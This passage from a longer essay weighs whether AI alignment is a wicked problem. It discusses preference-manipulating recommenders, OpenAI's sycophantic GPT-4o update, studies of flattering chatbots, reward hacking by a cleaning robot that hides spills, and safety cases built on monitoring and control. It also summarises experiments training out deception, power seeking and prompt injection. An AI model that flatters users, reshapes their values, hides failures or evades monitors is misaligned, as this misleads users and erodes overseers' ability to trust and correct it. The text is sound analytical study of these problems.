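Suppose a recommender system can show a user either news or outrage in each of five sessions. She values a session of news at 3 and a session of outrage at 1, but each session of outrage raises the value she puts on outrage by 1.

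| Values used to judge | Five sessions of news | Five sessions of outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial values | 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Her values at the time of each session | 5 × 3 = 15 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 |
| Her values in the last session | 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 × 5 = 25 |

News ranks higher by her initial values, and outrage ranks higher by her values in the last session. If each session is judged by the values she held at the time, the two plans tie. If the company asked her at the end, she could honestly say that she was glad to have seen so much outrage. Nobody disputes what happened in the five sessions, so the ranking depends entirely on which of her values are used to judge them.

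The system's choice can also depend on how far ahead it plans. Judged by the user's values at each moment, news scores 12 and outrage 10 over four sessions, but over six sessions outrage scores 21 and news 18. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a person who has two possible sets of values and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the person can be more satisfied in the long run with the second set, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change them, provided it maximises total satisfaction as judged by their values at each moment. Planning less far ahead is only a partial remedy, because a system that considers just the next click may serve clickbait, which raises engagement now but damages users' trust later.

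Current training methods favour one version of the person over another, often without anyone choosing to. A recommender system that maximises clicks uses a person's current values, because people click in whatever state of mind they are in. RLHF is closer to using final values, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when its flattery or authoritative tone can already have won them over. If developers learn someone's preferences once and then train a system to satisfy them, they are using initial values.

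### Why no simple objective is safe

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including these three, and found that each either allows influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious. Judging a system by a person's final values gives it the most freedom to manipulate them, because what they thought beforehand doesn't count.

Judging a system by people's initial values can hold them to preferences they no longer endorse, although it seems safer. If the company first learned the user's preferences after her five sessions of outrage, the system would treat her new taste as the standard, even if she later regretted it. Relying on initial values can also lead people into lives they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition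 would keep him writing and unhappy.

The other five objectives have different weaknesses.

| Objective | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Judge by the values the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve their values further, and can still encourage influence |
| Forbid any change to how the person's values would have developed, then maximise satisfaction at each moment | It may leave the system with little it can do |
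| Consider only the next step | It can reward clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Judge by one set of values that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose that set |
| Act only if every possible version of the person would find the policy at least as good as inaction | It may permit only inaction |

The last objective is attractive because it leaves no version of the person worse off. But suppose the user would read the news by herself if the system did nothing. Even one session of outrage would then be a loss by her initial values, so the system could show her only what she would have read anyway.

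Carroll and colleagues offer these simple examples as proof that each objective can fail, but the examples don't establish how often it would. They also assume that designers know exactly how a person's preferences respond to the system. Real designers would have to find this out, but the examples show that knowing it would not settle which preferences to serve.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model became sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users or flatter them. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal. OpenAI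 believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests before the release generally looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. After two days of monitoring, staff changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and the next day they began to restore the previous version. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

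This was mostly a case of a bad proxy. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the target had not changed, and the company had a written standard for recognising the fault. OpenAI also doesn't claim that a few days of flattery changed what users value.

One part of OpenAI's account does support the premise about deployment, because people's new use of the product gave its developers something new to get right. OpenAI writes that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier, and that it would now make this use a larger part of its safety work.

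### Experiments on flattering chatbots

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. Eleven models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The models also sided with the writer, on average, in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

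In three experiments, US participants received answers that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much the endorsing answers changed these ratings relative to the disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
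|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral style of answer | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with the answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict from the participant's life, in an eight-turn live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the style nor the label significantly changed these effects. Participants also rated the endorsing answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more willing to return for similar advice. If developers train models on such ratings, people's preference for agreement will make the next model more agreeable. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already, but their experiments did not test it.

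Because the experiments had no neutral condition, they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues say they left one out because people often took supposedly neutral answers as approval. Participants also gave their ratings after a single interaction about one conflict. Someone may become surer that he was right in one quarrel without changing his views about how people should treat each other. The experiments are therefore good evidence that chatbots change people's judgments, but weak evidence that they change lasting values.

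Sycophancy can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) mathematically models a user who receives evidence selected to fit her hypothesis. Suppose she suspects that a hidden rule allows only even numbers up to 100, when it allows any whole number up to 100, and she considers the two rules equally likely. An assistant gives her the examples 4, 10, 26, 8 and 52, all of which are valid under the true rule. If she takes them for a random sample, each is twice as likely under her rule as under the true one, so her confidence in the false rule rises from 50 per cent to 97 per cent.

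An assistant that flatters less may correct more mistakes, but people may not appreciate the corrections. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices using chatbots to solve problems, the less sycophantic chatbot changed more wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed opinions with four versions of a chatbot. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version 3.66 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one.

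Ordinary chatbots influence people too. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people who leaned either way on a question moved slightly towards the other side after chatting with a standard model, compared with a control group. Chats with a more sycophantic model had no clear effect of this kind. So flattery may do some of its harm by preserving opinions that a more candid conversation would have moderated. Developers can't avoid influencing people just by removing the flattery.

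### Whether feedback can be managed

Feedback is common in engineering, and designers can weaken a harmful loop by making the system respond less to its own effects, as the repaired policing program does when it discards records. In the model of repeated corrections, where each adjustment moves the target by k times its own size, this means keeping k below 1. The experiments show that k is probably above zero for some chatbots, but none followed people and models through repeated rounds of training, so nobody knows whether the corrections would settle.

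Even if the user's preferences and the system's recommendations did settle, the result might be bad. Suppose her taste for outrage stops growing once it reaches 5. Her preferences and the recommendations then match and stop changing, but by the preferences she had before the first session, the news would still be better. Engineers can therefore show that the loop is stable without showing that its result is good.

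Another reply is that some influence is welcome. A child might value video games at 3 and piano practice at 1, and each practice session might raise the value of piano by 1. The numbers are the same as in the outrage example, but most parents would prefer the child's later values and be glad that someone encouraged the practice. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that changing the story but not the mathematics can make the same influence seem desirable. Influence may even be the main reason for using an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

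Developers should not try to prevent every change in people's values, but they cannot tell good influence from bad by the rewards alone. They need a standard for what makes a change legitimate, such as whether the person understood what was happening and could have refused. People disagree about such standards, though less about extreme cases such as deception.

A person can sometimes say in advance which of her preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to disregard this and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it may be protecting her from a temptation she foresaw or overruling a considered change of mind. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

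Developers can also watch what happens after a release. They can give an update to a small group of users, keep another group on the old version, and compare the results, which Rittel and Webber's planners could not do with a freeway. OpenAI recognised its mistake within days and could restore the earlier model.

But monitoring works best when someone knows what to look for and the harm appears quickly. If the company tracked only the user's satisfaction with outrage, it would record 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which looks like steady improvement. By comparing her with users who saw only news, the company could learn that the system had changed her tastes, but not whether the change was good for her. Restoring the old software would not undo that change. After five sessions she values outrage at 6 and news at 3, so a return to news would now disappoint her.

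### When feedback makes a problem wicked

Feedback makes a problem merely dynamic when people still accept a standard that the system has not altered. Crime rates are that standard in the policing model, and the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy was that standard for GPT-4o. Developers may have to keep measuring and correcting indefinitely, but they can say what would count as a correction. The same is true when people start using a product in new ways, if they agree on what it would mean to handle the new use well.

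Feedback makes a problem wicked when a system changes the values people would use to judge it and they cannot agree which values should count. More data will not end that disagreement, and neither will waiting for people's preferences to settle, because the system will have helped to shape the preferences they end up with. This problem is most likely with companions, tutors, advisers and recommender systems, which talk to people or choose what they see for years. It is least likely with a system that has a narrow task and little contact with the people who judge it, such as a program that checks aircraft parts for cracks.

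If AI safety means only keeping very capable systems under human control, the feedback is mostly dynamic. Nearly everyone would reject a system that kept its power by persuading people to stop objecting, so they can agree to use their present values as the standard before anyone deploys it. No such agreement exists for an assistant that advises millions of people about their work, families and politics. Its developers have to decide which changes in its users they are willing to cause, and some of those users will later judge that decision by values the assistant helped form.

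## How alignment is divided into smaller problems

People often finish jobs that nobody could have described fully at the start. An architect designing a house may begin with only a budget, a number of rooms and a few conversations with the client. Simon (1973) used this example in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* to argue that people solve such problems by working through a series of smaller ones, each of which they can state. If alignment resembles the design of a house, researchers may be able to solve it without a definitive formulation.

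A well-structured problem, in Simon's sense, has a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver can also represent every possible situation and move, predict accurately how the world will respond, and do all the necessary computing in a practical amount of time. Simon thought that almost no real problem meets this standard. Even a whole game of chess fails it, because players can't calculate the best move and have to revise their estimates after every reply. Choosing a single move by a rough scoring rule comes much closer. He concluded that chess is "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large", and that the same is true of designing a house.

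Simon accepts much of what Rittel and Webber say about wicked problems. Nobody can list every material an architect might consider, since people have even built with ice. Models and drawings predict the finished building imperfectly; Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked. But the architect can divide the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electricity. When she reaches the heating, she remembers or looks up what a heating system has to do, such as keep the rooms at 70 °F when it is −5 °F outside. An engineer can then check whether a design will do that.

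An architect needs only the information that bears on the part of the design she is working on, and she can look up the rest later. This answers Rittel and Webber's argument that stating a problem completely would require listing every conceivable remedy in advance. Rittel and Webber also held that people make the most important decisions before the mathematics starts. Simon agrees that much of the effort goes into structuring the problem. But he argues that if this were all the real work, someone given a series of similar tasks would find only the first one difficult.

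Simon's other example is Sir Oswyn Murray's account, from the 1920s, of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords laid down the speed, armour and guns they wanted. Naval constructors drew the hull, engineers placed the propellers and funnels, and other specialists fitted in the magazines, torpedoes and wireless. Fourteen departments helped settle the details. Towards the end they usually found that their requirements overlapped, so they met to agree on the compromises that would harm the ship least, then sent the design to the Board for approval. Simon warns that people who divide a problem this way tend to neglect the links between its parts, and that a later decision may undo an earlier one.

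The navy's method depended on a Board that could settle disagreements, an authority Rittel and Webber's planners did not have above them. Simon's examples show how people cope when they lack knowledge, but offer little guidance for when people want different things. His answer therefore applies more readily to technical alignment than to target choice.

### Why dividing a problem helps

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) tells a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each had about 1,000 parts. If Tempus put down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it fell to pieces. Hora built stable units of ten parts, joined ten of these into a larger unit, and joined ten larger units into a watch. When he was interrupted, he lost only the unit he was working on.

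Suppose that each time either man adds a part, there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption. Tempus must add 1,000 parts in a row without one, which happens about 43 times in a million attempts. Hora completes a unit about nine times out of ten. If p is the chance of an interruption, an assembly of n pieces takes on average

(1/(1 − p)^n − 1) / p

steps. For ten pieces this is about 10.6 steps. Hora has to complete 111 units, which takes him about 1,170 steps, while Tempus needs about 2.3 million. Simon's own rough estimate was that Tempus would take four thousand times as long as Hora, but the formula gives about two thousand. The difference arises because Simon counted each of Hora's attempts as five parts, although most of them use all ten.

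Simon thought that in problem solving, a partial result plays the role of a stable unit if people can recognise it as progress. His example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, they would need only about 500. Dividing the lock into ten parts helps only because the clicks reveal when each part is right.

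Real problems seldom divide as cleanly as the safe does. Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those within each part. His example is a well-insulated building with fairly good walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Suppose the temperature difference between cubicles in the same room shrinks by 90 per cent every hour, while the difference between rooms shrinks by only 5 per cent. After three hours, a 20-degree difference between two cubicles has shrunk to 0.02 degrees, but a 10-degree difference between two rooms is still 8.6 degrees. The difference between the rooms takes about two days to fall below one degree.

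Someone who studies the building for an afternoon can therefore treat each room separately. Over a week the rooms affect one another, but one thermometer in each room is enough to follow what happens. If research problems were like this, a team could work on its own part for some time without following the other teams' work, and later it would need only a summary of their results.

Simon acknowledged that very few imaginable systems have this property, but he thought it was common in nature and in organisations, where most employees deal mainly with a few colleagues. He made an exception for consumption in an economy, because it has strong links to almost every industry. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a post on a social science blog, calls his account significantly incomplete because it leaves out later work on social systems as complex and adaptive. The introduction to a reprint of *The architecture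 of complexity* adds that real systems have connections that cut across their divisions, and says Simon hoped these would matter less. If target choice has similarly strong links to almost every part of alignment, researchers will have to keep returning to it whichever part they are working on.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was an influential early division of AI safety into smaller problems. The researchers, from Google, OpenAI and two universities, wanted problems that people could start experimenting on at once. They concentrated on accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected. They sorted accidents by what had gone wrong, and illustrated each kind with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

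| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The objective ignores things the system should leave alone | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that nobody intended | Cover a mess so that it cannot see it |
| Scalable oversight | People can judge the result but cannot afford to do so often | Treat a lost phone like a sweet wrapper |
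| Safe exploration | The system learns by trying things, and some are dangerous | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The system meets conditions unlike those in training | Clean a factory floor as if it were an office |

Amodei and colleagues assume a designer who already has a task in mind, so they do not address how to choose the task. They also leave privacy, fairness, security and economic effects to others, and they think accidents can be discussed usefully without extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines.

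Their work on side effects shows how research on a well-stated part of the problem can proceed. A solution would prevent, or at least limit, the incidental harm a robot can do, without anyone having to list every vase it shouldn't break. One idea is to penalise the robot for any difference between the office now and the office at the start, but the robot would then try to stop other people changing things too. A better idea is to compare the office with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing, although doing nothing isn't safe for a robot carrying a heavy box. Another is to penalise the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. Under one mathematical measure of influence, a button that cuts power to a million houses counts as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or not press it. A robot that minimised this measure might also smash a vase to remove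 the option of breaking it later.

People with very different politics can agree that these proposals fail and why, and the next proposal can avoid the same fault. But the problem still involves some value judgments. Amodei and colleagues point out that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, and that the concern is harm to other people's interests. A complete solution would therefore need some view about whose interests count.

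In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2016 list, divided the field more broadly into four areas. Robustness means withstanding attacks and unusual events, and monitoring means detecting hazards. "Alignment" here means reducing hazards in the models themselves, while "systemic safety" means reducing hazards in a model's surroundings, for example by improving defences against hackers. Some of this is easy to test. For example, an engineer can measure a model's robustness by attacking it and counting the failures. Systemic safety has no such obvious measure, but including it extended a technical list to some of what happens around AI systems. Hendrycks later called AI safety wicked in his textbook, so researchers can evidently divide the problem into parts without expecting it to be fully solved.

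### Intent alignment

In 2018, Paul Christiano, who also worked on the 2016 list, proposed a narrower aim called *intent alignment*, which a system has if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Suppose the student with the midnight deadline just wants to hand in something on time, but her assistant holds back her half-finished essay because it believes she wants to submit a complete one. The assistant has made a mistake, but it is still trying to do what she wants. The definition separates what a system is trying to do from how well it understands its operator and how competently it acts.

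In a 2019 talk, Christiano placed intent alignment in a tree of subproblems. At the top is the aim of making the arrival of powerful AI go well. Alignment is one branch, and others cover making systems competent and coping with their effects on society. An aligned system may cost more or perform worse than an unaligned one, a difference Christiano calls the "alignment tax". The alignment branch divides into persuading developers to accept this tax and finding training methods that reduce it. Further down is the problem of training a system to do things that no human teacher can demonstrate or judge. One answer is to build a better teacher, such as a person with AI assistants that answer smaller questions.

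The tree gives researchers a clear technical goal, a training method that produces intent-aligned systems at little extra cost. A critic can show that a proposed method fails by describing a case in which the system would try to do something other than what its operator wants. But an intent-aligned system would also help an operator with bad aims, such as a burglar, so people working on other branches would have to prevent this kind of misuse.

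Many researchers use one of the tree's lower divisions on its own, the one between outer and inner alignment. *Outer alignment* is the problem of choosing a training objective that rewards what the developers want. *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting the trained model to adopt that objective, instead of another one that earned the same rewards during training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced these terms in 2019. The boat that drove in circles was a failure of outer alignment, because it did what its score rewarded. In a later experiment, researchers trained an agent on a computer game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. This was a failure of inner alignment, because the agent had learned to go right even though the reward was correctly given for reaching the coin.

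To check an objective, researchers can ask whether the behaviour that scores highest is acceptable. To check whether a model has adopted that objective, they can separate things that always occurred together in training, as moving the coin did. Neither test settles what the objective should be. Theorists often divide alignment into similarly technical problems. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of large language models, identifies two fundamental ones: whether robust alignment is mathematically achievable, and whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning abilities or only draws out those it already had. Researchers could answer both questions without agreeing on values.

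### Two agendas built around safety cases

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind divides the problem. It covers only harms serious enough to damage humanity significantly, and leaves the exact threshold for society to decide. It sorts these harms into four areas by the kind of remedy each needs.

- *Misuse*: a user instructs the system to do harm, as when a hacker uses it to attack infrastructure.
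- *Misalignment*: the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.
- *Mistakes*: the system does harm without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that it did not know needed maintenance.
- *Structural risks*: harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues work on misuse and misalignment. They think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, can deal with most mistakes. They leave out structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily create. They also postpone the novel risks of superintelligence and concentrate on systems that match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They assume that AI will not suddenly become far more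 capable without a large increase in computing power or research effort. If this is right, they can test their methods on each generation of systems and correct any flaws in them before the next.

Their plan for misalignment has two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goal. This requires *amplified oversight*, which aims at judgments as good as a person would make if she understood all of a system's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers while a person judges. Training such a model also requires *robust training*, which looks for situations where the model still behaves badly and adds them to its training. The second assumes that the first has failed, so engineers limit the model's access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee they do not trust.

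A safety case combines the parts into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A developer might argue that the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried, that supervisors would notice harmful behaviour in time to stop it, that training gave the system the intended goal, or that researchers understand the finished model well enough to certify it. In 2025 Shah and colleagues thought that the first argument suited current models but might soon stop working, and that nobody was close to certifying a model by understanding it. They describe their plan as a roadmap with many problems still open.

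They also suggest that techniques for aligning models with "arbitrary training targets" would help governments regulate AI. This is close to the simple thesis that people can choose the values afterwards, a thesis Gabriel doubts.

The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute works backwards from the safety case, the argument a developer would need to make to show that its system is safe. In its 2025 agenda, the team proposed to sketch this argument, find the gaps in it, and turn each gap into a question for specialists. A complexity theorist could then help without becoming an expert on AI. One sketch concerns a system that learns honesty through debates, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. It requires four claims: that the system has become good at debating, that success in these debates implies it is mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest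 after deployment, and that its users can tolerate some errors. Researchers would solve part of the problem by proving one of these claims or finding strong evidence for it. The sketch covers honesty but not most of the other things people might want from an AI system.

### How two divisions treat reward hacking

Suppose engineers give the cleaning robot one point for every room that looks clean to its camera. Mopping up a spill takes ten minutes, and pulling a rug over it takes one. In an hour the robot can earn 6 points by mopping or 60 by hiding spills.

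In the 2016 division, the engineers have chosen the wrong objective, so they look for a reward that the robot cannot earn by hiding a mess. They may also need better oversight, because an inspector can easily find a spill by lifting a rug but doesn't have time to visit every room. If the robot loses ten points for each hidden spill she finds, it earns 60 × (1 − 10q) points an hour by hiding spills, where q is the chance that she finds a given spill. Mopping earns more once q is above 9 per cent. If she misses half of the hidden spills in the rooms she visits, she has to visit more than 18 per cent of the rooms for mopping to earn more.

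Shah and colleagues would call this misalignment if the robot knew that its developers did not want it to hide spills, and a mistake if it did not. A wet floor isn't a severe harm, but a more powerful system might hide something worse, and their plan offers several defences. A second copy of the model could tell the inspector to look under the rug, so that she misses fewer spills. Trainers could search for rooms in which the robot still cheats and add them to its training. They could also limit how much it experiments, so that it is less likely to discover the trick, although it may then miss some good ways of cleaning. If all this failed, a monitoring program might still detect the cheating.

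Rittel and Webber said that the way people explain a wicked problem determines the remedy. The same is true when a cleaning robot hides spills under the rug. Engineers who blame the objective will rewrite the reward, while those who blame the oversight will help the inspector find hidden spills. With poverty, competing explanations lead to a dispute that evidence cannot settle. But nobody wants the spills hidden, so engineers can try both remedies and count how many spills remain. This is a strong reason to think that this part of alignment is tame. A chatbot that flatters users to get better ratings is a harder case, because some users like the flattery.

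### Whether precise versions of the problem are wicked

Simson Garfinkel argues more generally against calling AI problems wicked in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, which he wrote with Gavin Leech and colleagues. The ten problems come from AI2050, a philanthropic programme that wants them solved by 2050. They include overcoming the technical limits of current systems, aligning AI with human goals and governing it well. Garfinkel claims that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of these problems are not wicked, though he admits that it is tempting to call them that.

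He recommends separating the facts in a problem from the values. If a problem is largely about facts, it should have a near-optimal solution once people agree on a loss function, a formula that combines many considerations into a single score. Engineers can design a city's water pipes and sewers this way. Overcoming AI's technical limits is similar, because researchers agree on how to check whether a new system can do something earlier ones could not.

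Garfinkel concedes that problems that directly involve human values, including alignment, are "better candidates" for being wicked. They have no stopping rule, nobody can test a proposed solution conclusively, and people judge a solution by how well it fits their own values. For example, people who prefer democracy would see a technology that helps informed voters control AI as progress, while supporters of a totalitarian state would hope for different breakthroughs.

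Garfinkel's argument depends on people agreeing about the loss function, but Rittel and Webber thought that settling such a measure was the wicked part. Garfinkel doesn't say what a precise version of alignment would be. Christiano's intent alignment is one candidate, but it becomes precise by leaving the operator to decide what to want. Someone working on another part of the problem still has to deal with disagreements about values. Making the problem more precise can therefore tame technical alignment without taming AI safety as a whole.

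It would be a substantial result if engineers could reliably make a system pursue any target they gave it. People would still disagree about values, but they would be arguing about goals they could carry out. Garfinkel hopes only for partial solutions to the more precisely defined problems, and wants to keep open the possibility that people will be closer to solving them in 2050.

### Four conditions for a useful division

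Solving the parts separately solves the whole problem only under certain conditions. One is that every serious way of failing belongs to some part, but nobody has a complete list of the ways AI might go wrong. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas do not cover everything and that they work on only two of them. This is reasonable for one company, but someone has to check that others are working on what it leaves out, especially target choice and structural risks. The Singapore priorities are broader because they include society's resilience.

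Dividing alignment into problems that are easier to judge may help, but only if researchers can test correctly whether each one has been solved. A test that wrongly indicates success could be worse than an inconclusive one, because researchers would have no reason to return to the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a similar danger when AI agents carry out alignment research. Even agents that are not trying to sabotage the research are likely to produce convincing work that contains undetected systematic errors.

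Dividing alignment into smaller problems works only if solving one does not undo another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want may be more useful to someone who wants to do harm. This connects misalignment and misuse, the two areas on which Google DeepMind concentrates. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and that good governance and measures to control AI systems would also reduce the risk.

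Finally, there has to be a way to recombine the parts and check the result. The navy held conferences for this purpose, and AI developers hope to use safety cases. The chance that the whole works depends on how the parts fit together. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent. Layers of defence are more reliable combined than alone, because only one has to succeed. If three independent safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, only 0.1 per cent get past all three.

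But safeguards may share a weakness, for instance if the same kind of model runs all of them. Suppose 5 per cent of dangerous actions would get past any safeguard of this kind. Each safeguard could still miss 10 per cent when tested alone, but the three together would miss about 5 per cent, fifty times as many as the engineers expected. Testing each safeguard only by itself would not reveal the shared weakness. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* likewise warns that errors can arise when people or AI agents combine many related findings into an overall judgment of safety.

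## Whether the smaller problems can be solved separately

Researchers can divide AI safety into smaller problems in many ways, but a division saves work only if they can solve one problem without disrupting the others. According to the coupling premise, they can't, because whichever problem they solve first, work on the next will force them to revise that solution.

### How much coupling a division can stand

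A toy model illustrates what the premise requires. Suppose two teams are preparing an AI agent for office work. One team decides how many tools the agent may use and the other decides how closely people supervise it, each on a scale from 0 to 10. More tools call for closer supervision, and closer supervision makes it safe to allow more tools. Each team wants its setting to equal c times the other team's setting plus a constant, where c is the coupling. The constant is chosen so that both teams are satisfied when both settings are 5.

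The supervision team starts at 6, which is one too high. In each round, the tools team adjusts to the latest level of supervision, then the supervision team adjusts to the new set of tools. Each adjustment multiplies the error by c, so a full round multiplies it by c².

| Supervision setting | Coupling 0.3 | Coupling 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| After one round | 5.09 | 6.44 |
| After two rounds | 5.01 | 7.07 |
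| After three rounds | 5.00 | 7.99 |

With a coupling of 0.3, the error shrinks to 9 per cent of its size every round, and the teams hardly need to talk. With a coupling of 1.2, it grows by 44 per cent every round. Many weak couplings can do as much damage as a strong one. If five teams adjust at the same time, and each has a coupling of 0.3 with each of the other four, the couplings for each team add up to 1.2 and an error they all share grows by 20 per cent every round.

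When the coupling is strong, working on the parts separately fails, but the whole problem may still have a solution. One team in charge of both settings could solve the two equations together and choose 5 straight away, even with a coupling of 1.2. Problems can therefore be more or less separable, and researchers can measure how separable they are by changing one part of a system and recording what happens to the rest.

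### Fixing ten failures one at a time

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the most detailed recent evidence that the smaller problems can be worked on separately. In the study, AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small language models.

| Failure | What the model does |
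|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Gains a needless advantage by covert or harmful means |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it privately "knows" is false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
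| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how far a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, so a rise from 60 to 80 out of 100 would close half of it. They combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, while one that closes 30 per cent on all three scores 30.

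Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. A method could use about half an hour of training on one processor and could not copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the trained model measurably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on larger models, and in conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the misbehaviour.

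For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the provoked conversations improved in almost every case. But the size of the improvement varied a good deal. The best method for deception closed 82 per cent of the gap, while the best for sycophancy closed about 26 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed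 20 per cent.

The contest was uneven because the researchers could not test an idea and improve it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how well they did. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they accept that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them, which bears more directly on decomposition. Once people had stated the problem and chosen the tests, they could hand the rest of the work to the agents.

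The tests had to be broad enough for the agents to fix the underlying failure and not just raise a benchmark score. When the agents worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection, the winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 per cent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

These experiments did not test whether one fix undoes another, because the agents repaired each failure in a separate copy of a small model and nobody put all ten repairs into the same model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a method could have caused a different failure without affecting its score.

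### Fixing ten failures together

Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on two larger open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Twelve agents worked on each model for a week. They had to improve ten behaviours at once, from a slightly different list that included self-harm and child safety. An AI auditor judged each trained version in 548 hostile conversations.

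Of the 340 versions of the smaller model, 116 improved on all of these behaviours, as did 141 of the 227 versions of the larger one. Few versions would have done so if the behaviours had been in serious conflict. The behaviour that got worse most often was giving help that could cause harm, which worsened in 135 versions of the smaller model. These losses were usually small. A rule that rejected any significant loss applied only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger.

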